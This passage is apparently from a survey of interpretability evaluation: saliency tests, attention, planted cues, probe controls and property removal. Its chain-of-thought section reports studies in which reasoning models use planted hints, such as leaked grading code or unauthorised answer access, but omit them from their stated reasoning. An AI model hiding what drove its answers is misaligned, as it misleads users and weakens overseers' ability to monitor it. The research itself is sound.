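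Researchers still use these tests, often several together. For example, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) acknowledges that the shape of deleted regions can leak information, and it reports ROAD alongside its insertion and deletion results. ROAD guards against this leak but doesn't remove the bias toward blurry maps.

### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, left the image intact and changed only how it is written as numbers. Suppose a neuron in the first layer computes w · x + b. Add a constant vector m to every input and change b to b − w · m. Then

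w · (x + m) + b − w · m = w · x + b

so the neuron's activation is the same as before, and so is everything that follows. The two networks have the same weights and give the same output for each pair of corresponding inputs. The researchers argue that an explanation should therefore be the same too.

They applied this to MNIST digits, coding black as 0 and white as 1 for one network, and black as −1 and white as 0 for the other. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input did not. If the slope at a white pixel is 2, the pixel scores 2 × 1 = 2 in the first network and 2 × 0 = 0 in the second. Integrated Gradients gave matching maps when the baseline was a black image in both codings, but not when it was all zeros, which is black in the first coding and white in the second. Kindermans and colleagues also made the black baseline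 fail by adding a checkerboard pattern to every input, and the checkerboard appeared in the map of a digit.

These failures would disappear if the baseline moved with the input, since (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′. Integrated Gradients therefore fails the test more because the comparison is badly specified than because the formula is defective. The problem still matters in practice, because software routinely shifts pixel values before an image reaches the network, and a user who leaves the baseline at zero may not know which image zero represents. Passing the test proves little, since Guided Backpropagation passes it. Sarpong and Commey note in their survey that people can also deliberately alter attribution maps while hardly changing the prediction.

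### Swapping attention weights

A network uses its attention weights to compute its output, which makes them look like a safer kind of explanation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this idea on networks that classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most were LSTMs, which read a text word by word and carry information along. The network produces a list of activations hₜ at each word and bases its output on the weighted sum Σ αₜhₜ, where the αₜ are the attention weights.

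Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with gradient scores. The average rank correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47 for LSTMs, depending on the task and class, and between 0.48 and 0.84 for simpler networks that process each word separately.

Next they kept the hₜ fixed and changed the weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. The weights they found often differed from the originals by close to the maximum possible amount. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. The main exception was positive cases in a task of detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where a few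 telling words determine the answer.

The likely reason is that an LSTM mixes information between words. The activations at "was" may already contain the effect of "waste". If the activations at two positions push the output equally towards "negative", moving weight from one position to the other doesn't change the output. A heatmap over the words doesn't show this, because the weights apply to activations rather than to words.

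Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) reply in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the correlation results but disputing the swaps. A trained component computes the weights, and Jain and Wallace bypassed it by choosing new weights separately for each text. An average film review has 179 words, and the network reduces their activations to a single number, so some other weights should be expected to give the same result. Finding another explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

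Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the networks needed attention. When every word was given equal weight, the F1 score on one news task fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, where 1 is perfect. We can learn little about attention by swapping weights in such a task, because the network hardly needs it. In diabetes detection, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

They then trained a second network to match the outputs of the first while using different attention weights. On film reviews, the new network performed as well as the original with clearly different weights, but the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately. They also gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that sees each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, this network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.905 with the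 original LSTM's weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to differ. On one task, distinguishing two types of anaemia, the original weights had no such advantage over the alternative ones.

Jain and Wallace established that more than one set of attention weights can produce the same output, so a heatmap alone can't show that the network reached its answer because of the highlighted words. Wiegreffe and Pinter established that trained weights usually contain information about which words are useful for the task. This doesn't make the weights faithful explanations, since weights can help a second network without describing how the first one used its inputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge this and advise caution to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation".

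Later work complicates the evidence from models trained to have different attention weights. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that very different weights may reflect another legitimate way of doing the task, and that one can't tell whether they do without knowing which explanations are plausible for the data. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train such models for question answering and sentence inference but could not get clearly different weights.

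The original dispute concerned LSTMs with one attention layer, whereas a transformer has many heads in many layers. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model that had been told not to use a particular word. In the cases where the model was most inclined to use the word, attention to the word in the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed. Attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 either way. These averages can't explain why the model obeyed in some cases and not in others, though they could hide differences between individual heads.

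## Planting a cue and checking whether the explanation reveals it

Cedro and Chlebus could not tell whether their networks had ignored the collapsed lungs or the maps were wrong. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by deciding in advance what the network will rely on. They plant a cue in the training data, for example by pasting a hospital's tag onto every X-ray of one class. They then confirm that the network depends on the cue by checking that pasting the tag onto other X-rays switches the prediction to that class. Finally, they check whether the explanation shows the cue. With language models, they can skip the training and put the cue in the question. Researchers test sparse autoencoders in a similar way, using synthetic data with known features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) discusses the reverse test, in which researchers analyse a system known to lack the relevant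 mechanism and see whether they still get an explanation.

### Planted bugs in image classifiers

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested attribution methods on four kinds of bug. To create the first, the researchers pasted every bird in a set of photographs onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When they showed the network backgrounds with no animal in them, it labelled 97% with the animal that had been paired with that background, so it had learned to use the background as a shortcut.

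Most of the maps showed this. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with a mask that marked exactly the background. For 13 of the 15 methods, the structural similarity (SSIM) was between 0.44 and 0.70, whereas random noise scored almost zero. The exceptions were SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, at 0.06 and 0.08, although these two had done best in the retraining test by Hooker and colleagues. They scored 0.89 and 0.98 against a second mask, which was weighted by a map of the background alone. That mask is itself partly an attribution map, so the first comparison is cleaner.

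The other bugs were harder to see. In one experiment, the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels. They then compared an image's map from a network trained on its correct label with its map from a network trained on the wrong label. The maps were similar (SSIM 0.73 to 0.99), so they would not help an engineer find the mislabelled images. The maps could still be faithful, since a network that has memorised "bird" for a picture of a dog may well recognise the picture by the dog. In another experiment, gradient maps of clothing images looked similar whether the network had been trained on clothing or on handwritten digits (SSIM 0.70), but their pixel rankings were uncorrelated. The experiment on the last bug, accidentally re-initialised weights, repeated the randomisation test and confirmed that Guided Backpropagation hardly responds to the upper layers.

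Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for dog-breed classifiers. Participants who saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps gave a median rating of 2 out of 5 to a network that relied on backgrounds and 4 to a sound one. With Integrated Gradients, both networks received a median rating of 3. Participants rejected the networks with other bugs more firmly, but mainly because they saw wrong predictions.

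### A cue that the user does not suspect

In the background test, every image contained the cue and the researchers knew where to look. An engineer who inherits a faulty network has neither advantage. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore asked whether explanations would alert someone who did not already suspect the cue. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class. They measured a network's dependence on the cue by

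score = P(f(x + cue) = j | f(x) ≠ j)

where j is the class that carried the cue in training. This is the probability that adding the cue switches the prediction to j. They called a network "spurious" if its score was above 0.85, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

They then compared maps by SSIM. These are their results for the tag on hand X-rays, which the networks used to estimate a child's stage of bone development:

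| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network, tagged image, against a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Spurious against normal network, untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Normal network, tagged image, against a mask of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they highlighted it only somewhat less when the network ignored it. An engineer who saw such a map could easily reject a sound network. None of the four methods reliably revealed that a network depended on the blur, even when the researchers tested for it.

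The comparison on untagged images represents the situation of an engineer who has only ordinary X-rays to inspect. If the two networks' maps look alike on these images, the engineer cannot tell from them that anything is wrong. Guided Backpropagation clearly fails this test. The lower values for the other methods are hard to interpret, because separately trained networks can produce different maps anyway, and an engineer has no normal network for comparison.

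Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how much a class score depends on a user-defined concept. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but not the blur. When they supplied only legitimate medical concepts, the results for spurious and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable. Influence functions rank training images by their effect on a prediction. They returned more images containing the cue when the network was spurious, but only if the researcher started from an image that contained the cue.

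In a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues and told the other nothing. In the unwarned group, the median rating for a network that relied on a spurious cue was 3 out of 5 with SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions, and 4 with no explanation. The explanations made people a little more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. In the warned group, only people using TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

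Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that people may miss information that the explanations contain. They also criticise the similarity measures. In their test, a heatmap constructed to be ideal scored 1.000 against the correct map, and one made of pure noise still scored 0.965.

They instead trained a classifier to judge from an explanation whether it came from a spurious network. For each of three cues (a square, a stripe and added noise), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on simple images of shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the rest. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifier reached 72% to 83% with heatmaps, 80% to 89% with influential training examples and 71% to 74% with extracted concepts. With heatmaps for images of the affected class that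 did not contain the cue, it reached 84% to 90%.

This is good evidence that the explanations differ systematically. However, the classifier was trained on labelled explanations from many networks with the same cue, which is more help than even the warned participants had. Cardozo and colleagues show that the explanations contain information about the cue, but not that anyone could find it without first knowing what kind of cue to look for.

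A planted cue may also be easier to spot than a natural one. The tag has sharp edges, a fixed position and a near-perfect link to one class. By contrast, Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the image, and that cue may not have a location for a heatmap to mark. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from such set-ups may not carry over to real debugging, and calls for a collection of carefully designed decoys.

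### Hints that language models use but do not mention

Turpin and colleagues applied the design to language models in 2023. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes how they added text to the prompt that suggested a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their written reasoning didn't mention it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic and professional subjects, and GPQA, which is harder, and inserted a hint pointing to an option the model had not chosen. There were six hints:

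- a user's opinion
- an answer that the model had supposedly given earlier
- a black square beside the right option in each worked example
- an answer key in the question's metadata
- leaked grading code
- a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer

If the model switched to the hinted option, Chen and colleagues checked whether its reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 frequently failed to do so, acknowledging some hints as little as 25% of the time. However, Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than models without reasoning training.

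*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026), a post about work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is the broadest recent measurement. It covers 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Redwood found that every model still followed some incorrect hints, although Anthropic had written in 2025 that the test no longer worked because its newer models rarely used the hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints especially often but rarely mentioned them, while the open-weight models were the most likely to mention the hints they followed. OpenAI, Google and, for its newer models, Anthropic release only a summary of the reasoning, so a model may have mentioned a hint in its full reasoning that the summary left out.

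All 30 models acknowledged incorrect hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the reason is that a model can switch to the hinted option without using the hint. When asked again without a hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered about 15% of the questions it had first got wrong, and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. Chen and colleagues corrected for chance switches, but assumed that these spread evenly over the options. For example, if 4 answers in 100 move to the two options other than the original and hinted answers, the correction assumes that 2 would have moved to the hinted option by chance. When the hinted option is correct, the true number is probably higher. Dropping the questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint reduced the median gap to 19 points.

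*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) asked three small models each question up to 500 times with each hint and without one. Comparing how often the models gave the hinted answer with and without the hint provides much better evidence of influence than seeing the answer switch once.

The results also depend on which judge assesses the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) gives an overall faithfulness rate of 69.7% with Claude Sonnet as the judge, but 82.6% with a pipeline that combines text-matching rules and another language model. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, the Redwood experiments produced a much higher rate for DeepSeek-R1 than Chen and colleagues had published, but with the older Claude 3 Opus the rate was similar to theirs. R1 also followed incorrect hints far less often in the Redwood experiments than Chen and colleagues had reported, which a change of judge cannot explain.

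One disputed case shows why judges disagree. R1 was asked what a doctor should do when a competent 87-year-old patient refuses insulin, and leaked code marked "seek a legal guardian" as the right answer. In its reasoning, R1 mentioned the code several times, argued against relying on it and concluded that the doctor should respect the refusal. R1 then answered "seek a legal guardian", citing the patient's age and isolation but not the code. The newer judge counted the reasoning as faithful because R1 had mentioned the code there and its answer evidently depended on the code. The older judge did not, because R1 had argued for a different answer in its reasoning.

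The visible answer may also omit what the chain of thought includes. In *Lie to Me*, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its answers, so a user who sees only the answer would not learn about the hint.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, placed cues outside the question. The cues revealed a user's preference, such as liberal or conservative politics, either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned, such as emails. Their standard was also stricter, because the reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not just mention the preference. All 15 open-weight models met this standard less often when the cue came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. A good result with hints in the question may therefore not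 hold when a model reads someone's emails.

Their evidence that the models used the cue is weaker than in the hint tests. In each condition, 43% to 58% of answers followed the preference, but a model that took sides regardless of the cue would match it about half the time. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, although an answer could still match by coincidence.

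### Whether an omission makes the reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers who use hints confuse an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. A short text can't list everything that influenced an answer, and what it does include may still be accurate. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models: when a hint changed an answer, the reasoning left out the hint at least 80% of the time. They then applied other tests to those cases, such as replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the text had contributed to those answers.

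They also separated the hint's direct effect from its effect through the reasoning. Let x be the question and c the reasoning it produces, let xₕ and cₕ be the same with the hint, and let p be the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions,

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Suppose p(x, c) is 0.1. If adding the hint alone raises it to 0.3, the direct effect is 0.2. If substituting the new reasoning alone raises it to 0.6, the indirect effect is 0.5. With a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. The reasoning therefore affected the answer and was not just a justification added afterwards. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* reaches a similar conclusion, and suggests that models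 may leave out a hint because mentioning it doesn't help them reach the answer.

This refutes the claim that such reasoning plays no part in the answer, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is an accurate explanation. If a hint leads a model to write a bad argument for option B, and the argument then leads it to choose B, the indirect effect is large. A reader would still think that the model chose B on its merits.

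Zaman and Srivastava's third argument is that models do mention the hint if given more chances. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of k would mention it. For the professor hint and the model Gemma, this reached almost 0.9 at k = 16. But even a 10% chance per chain would give a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.81, for 16 chains, and a user normally sees only one. For the metadata and black-square hints, the probability barely rose. They take this difference between hints as evidence that the mentions are not just luck, although a very low chance per chain would also give a nearly flat curve. Their judge was also poor. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated their other tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words and got the same results, but false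 mentions could still inflate the estimates here, because the judge will report more of them in 16 chains than in one.

Another reply is that simple hints are an unusually hard test of disclosure, because a model can copy an answer without writing anything down. In *LLM CoTs Remain Monitorable*, 11 models followed simple hints without acknowledging them much more often than the baseline, but followed hints that required computation only about as often as the baseline. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* recommends treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad for hard tasks instead of expecting it to record every step. This standard is reasonable for monitoring behaviour that takes planning, but less reassuring for a loan applicant, since a bias can change a decision without any calculation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin,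 Janiak and colleagues, 2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts without planted hints.

A model's activations may show that it used a hint its text doesn't mention. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes predicted hint use before the model had written any reasoning. These probes did as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought, and probes applied after the reasoning did better.

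## Controls for probes: what is encoded and what is used

Probes can detect hints that a model's text leaves out, so they may help when its explanations are unfaithful. But because a probe is itself trained, it may have learned the task on its own instead of extracting the answer from the network. Even if the network does encode the property, it may not use it.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. If activations preserve everything in the input, a large enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Hewitt and Liang therefore trained each probe a second time, on a control task whose labels the network had no reason to encode. For part-of-speech tagging, which had 45 possible tags, they gave each distinct word a tag drawn at random. If "dog" draws "verb",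 every "dog" in the training and test sentences counts as a verb. No rule of grammar connects these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They then computed

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They probed ELMo, a language model with one layer that encodes each word separately and two LSTM layers that add context. On the first LSTM layer, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random tags right, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The extra capacity added 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random tags. Because the larger probe can memorise so well, its 97.3% is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar.

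| Probe | What it read | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first LSTM layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units | ELMo, first LSTM layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units | ELMo, first LSTM layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, second LSTM layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained LSTM layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

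Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 while barely reducing accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes, randomly switches off units during training, but it did not help the larger probes on this task. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the probe with 1,000 hidden units got 92.3% right, compared with 89.0% for the simplest probe. However, the 1,000-unit probe scored slightly higher on the control task, at 93.0%.

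Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change their order. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second LSTM layer than on the first, but more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer and that the probe uses their identity to guess the part-of-speech tag. If so, the first layer's slightly higher accuracy doesn't show that it represents parts of speech better.

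### Probing untrained networks

Another control keeps the real labels but replaces trained layers with random ones. Hewitt and Liang credit Zhang and Bowman with finding in 2018 that part-of-speech probes are almost as accurate on LSTM layers with random weights as on trained layers. Probes on trained layers were clearly more accurate only when the probes had less training data. In Hewitt and Liang's own experiment, a probe on a random LSTM on top of ELMo's trained word layer reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for a probe on ELMo's second LSTM layer. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer might seem to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

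Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but it gives little evidence of where the property comes from. The untrained LSTM layer had a selectivity of 20.6 because it passed on information from the trained word layer below it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT whose weights were all random, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several components of these averages correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative, at the usual 5% significance level. About one test in 20 will do so by chance, and a standard correction for the number of tests should remove such results. The title refers to an equivalent demonstration from 2009, a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon's brain appeared to respond to photographs of people because the standard analysis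 did not make this correction.

A probe on the random network also predicted sentiment better than chance. This may be because the network, even with random weights, gives each word its own fixed list of numbers before mixing in the context. The average over a sentence therefore still contains some information about which words occurred, and a probe can learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews.

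The paper proposes comparing the trained network with randomised copies of it instead of with guessing. Researchers run the same analysis on B copies and compute

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, p is 1/101, or about 0.01, if none matches the trained network, and 8/101, or about 0.08, if seven do. Adding 1 to both the number of matches and the number of copies keeps the rate of false alarms at or below the chosen level, however few copies there are. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just below 0.05.

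The paper applies this test to three sets of probes. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the 100 random copies. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the copies, and the effects were much smaller than when the baseline was always naming the most common tag.

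The third set of probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160M. The copies kept the trained word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before the first layer, and randomised only the layers after them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, about 100 standard deviations better than guessing. After the random layers, a probe could still explain about 38%. Probes on the trained model's last layers did better than that, by about 25 standard deviations. So the trained layers had learned something about geography, but much of what a probe could find in them was already in the embeddings.

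A network can encode a property even if the probing result fails this test. For example, a probe can read sentiment from BERT's activations, so they do contain information about it. But a probe can get about as much from random layers, so its accuracy is no evidence that training created the information. The fair comparison also depends on the claim. Fully random copies show what a probe can get from the words themselves, while copies with trained embeddings show what the later layers add.

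### Effort or information

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, keep the random baselines but replace accuracy with a measure of effort. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, and that Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of ½, sending that label costs 1 bit; at a probability of 0.99, it costs about 0.015 bits. Bob also needs the probe, and there are two ways to count its cost. One adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. In the other, Alice sends the labels in blocks, and both of them retrain the probe after each block:

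total length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(next block of labels)

Here K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block (which Alice sends without a probe), and pᵢ is the probability given by a probe trained on the first i blocks. If the activations have a clear structure, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the total message is short.

On ELMo's first LSTM layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones, a seemingly small difference. The description length, which includes the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, was 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones, or about 0.09 and 0.5 bits per word. On the word layer, accuracy was misleading. The probe did better on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), although the random tags took 267 kilobits and the real ones 163. Voita and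 Titov tried ten sizes of probe on this layer. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, but the description length was shorter for the real tags for all ten.

The measure also separates trained networks from untrained ones, though less sharply. In a second set of part-of-speech experiments, the labels took 209 kilobits with ELMo's first LSTM layer and 273 with a random layer in its place. The random layer was still much better than the word layer alone, which took 483. One exception was the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. On that task, ELMo's second LSTM layer took slightly more bits than a random layer when the weights were counted directly, but fewer with the block method.

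Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the premise that a probe can be too good. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the activations R and the property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's average cross-entropy loss, in bits per label, can't be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting this loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the activations carry about the property. A better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that "learned the task" and one that found the property in the activations, and researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train.

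The uncertainty about English parts of speech, H(T), was 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits, and a probe on fastText, which gives each word the same numbers in every context, reduced it to 0.39. BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. Across 11 languages, BERT did better in only five. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that most of the information about a word's part of speech comes from the word alone, which makes this a poor task for testing how well a network represents context.

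Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that their theory has an awkward consequence if every sentence produces different activations. One could then in principle recover the sentence from the activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore reveal facts about the language but nothing about the network. The same argument applies to a random network that keeps sentences distinct. Training can still change how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues agree that this ease of extraction should be studied, but they leave others to define it. One possible definition uses description length.

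They also object to control tasks directly. In real language, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best possible solution to the control task is therefore a lookup table that stores each word's tag and assigns the most common tag to new words. Choosing probes for selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

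In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", Hewitt and Liang's larger probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe usually got it right. They suspect that the larger probe combined separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" in a way that ELMo, the network being probed, did not. Pimentel and colleagues instead take the error as a reason to use a still better probe. The example can't settle the disagreement, because nobody knows which distinctions ELMo itself makes.

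*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a network cannot help a probe learn a control task's random labels. The paper tested a method that probes a language model with prompts. The method scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. Selectivity would have ranked it worst among the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers also suggests that the network matters, since the same linear probe learned the random tags better from one layer than from another. Selectivity thus depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily the probe can identify words from the activations.

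Control tasks are still in use, but a control rules out only the shortcut it was built to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's chain of thought would succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position and retrained the probes. It scored them by the probability of ranking a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must have picked up something besides position.

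### Encoded without being needed

Even a probe that passes all these controls shows only a correlation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request. The probed layer might not compute refusal, because an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both the refusal and the probed activations.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode only what they need. Their networks had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers selected about 70,000 training pairs in which the main verb of both sentences was in the past tense. Tense never varied in these pairs, so it couldn't help a network trained on them choose an answer. For comparison, the researchers trained other networks on the same number of ordinary pairs, then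 probed both sets of networks for tense.

The results were almost identical. For an LSTM that averages its activations over the sentence, the probe's accuracy on tense was 82.8% with past-tense training and 82.9% with ordinary training, where guessing would give 50%. The results for the number of the subject, singular or plural, were also close (78.8% and 79.5%). Memorising verbs can't explain the tense result, because the words that carried the tense in the probe's test sentences did not appear in its training sentences.

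Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which the researchers had taken from an earlier system trained on a large body of text. When they started from random embeddings and trained on the full set of sentence pairs, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which was still better than guessing. In artificial tasks, Ravichander and colleagues found that networks encoded a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the task. Their networks were older and simpler than transformers, but one clear case is enough to refute the inference that a property must be needed for the task because it is encoded.

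### Removing a property

Researchers can test whether a network uses a property by removing that property from the activations and seeing what happens to the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), testing, for example, whether it needs part-of-speech information to predict a missing word. They found that a property's importance for word prediction did not correlate with how well a conventional probe could read it.

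The usual way to remove a property relies on probes. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations h, and its weights define a direction w. If w has length 1, then

h′ = h − (h · w) w

deletes everything along that direction. For h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), this gives (0, 4). In amnesic probing, researchers train a new probe on the result, delete its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance.

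Many studies stop after the first deletion. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this is a mistake. Suppose a network stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy disables the probe, but a new probe can read the second. If the network uses only the first copy, its output suffers even though h still encodes y. If it uses only the second, its output doesn't change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the network does not use y.

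Jiang trained small networks on tasks that require tracking information, such as whether a string of bits has so far contained an odd number of ones. After Jiang deleted one direction, newly trained probes were almost always as accurate as before, and the networks lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy on the bit-counting task and a similar one that involved combining permutations. Repeated deletion, however, destroyed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network. Deleting the same number of random directions destroyed at most 4%.

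In one run of the tenth combination, a new probe did barely better than guessing (51.4%) after 23 deletions, yet the network solved the task as well as before. This is what we would expect if the network didn't need the property, but it might still have used the information in a non-linear form, which these deletions don't remove. Jiang notes that no known method removes every non-linear trace.

Deletion can leave some of a property behind, and it can also destroy unrelated information. Jiang's third task, tracking how deeply brackets are nested, shows how hard it can be to avoid both errors. In the transformer, deleting 100 directions out of 128 dimensions still left a new probe 31% accurate, compared with 9% for guessing. Deleting 100 random directions also destroyed 59% of the network's accuracy above chance, so the damage was no longer specific to the probe's directions. With 32 deletions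 the damage was much more specific, at 83% for the probe's directions and 4% for random ones, but more of the property remained. Canby and colleagues, whom *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites on the trade-offs of causal methods, studied this tension between removing all of a concept and removing nothing else.

Kumar and colleagues objected in 2022 that random deletions can't reveal damage to information correlated with the property. If most of the past-tense sentences in a probe's training data are about history, the probe's direction may partly encode the topic. Deleting this direction would then impair anything that depends on the topic, while deleting a random direction probably wouldn't. The researcher would wrongly attribute the damage to tense.

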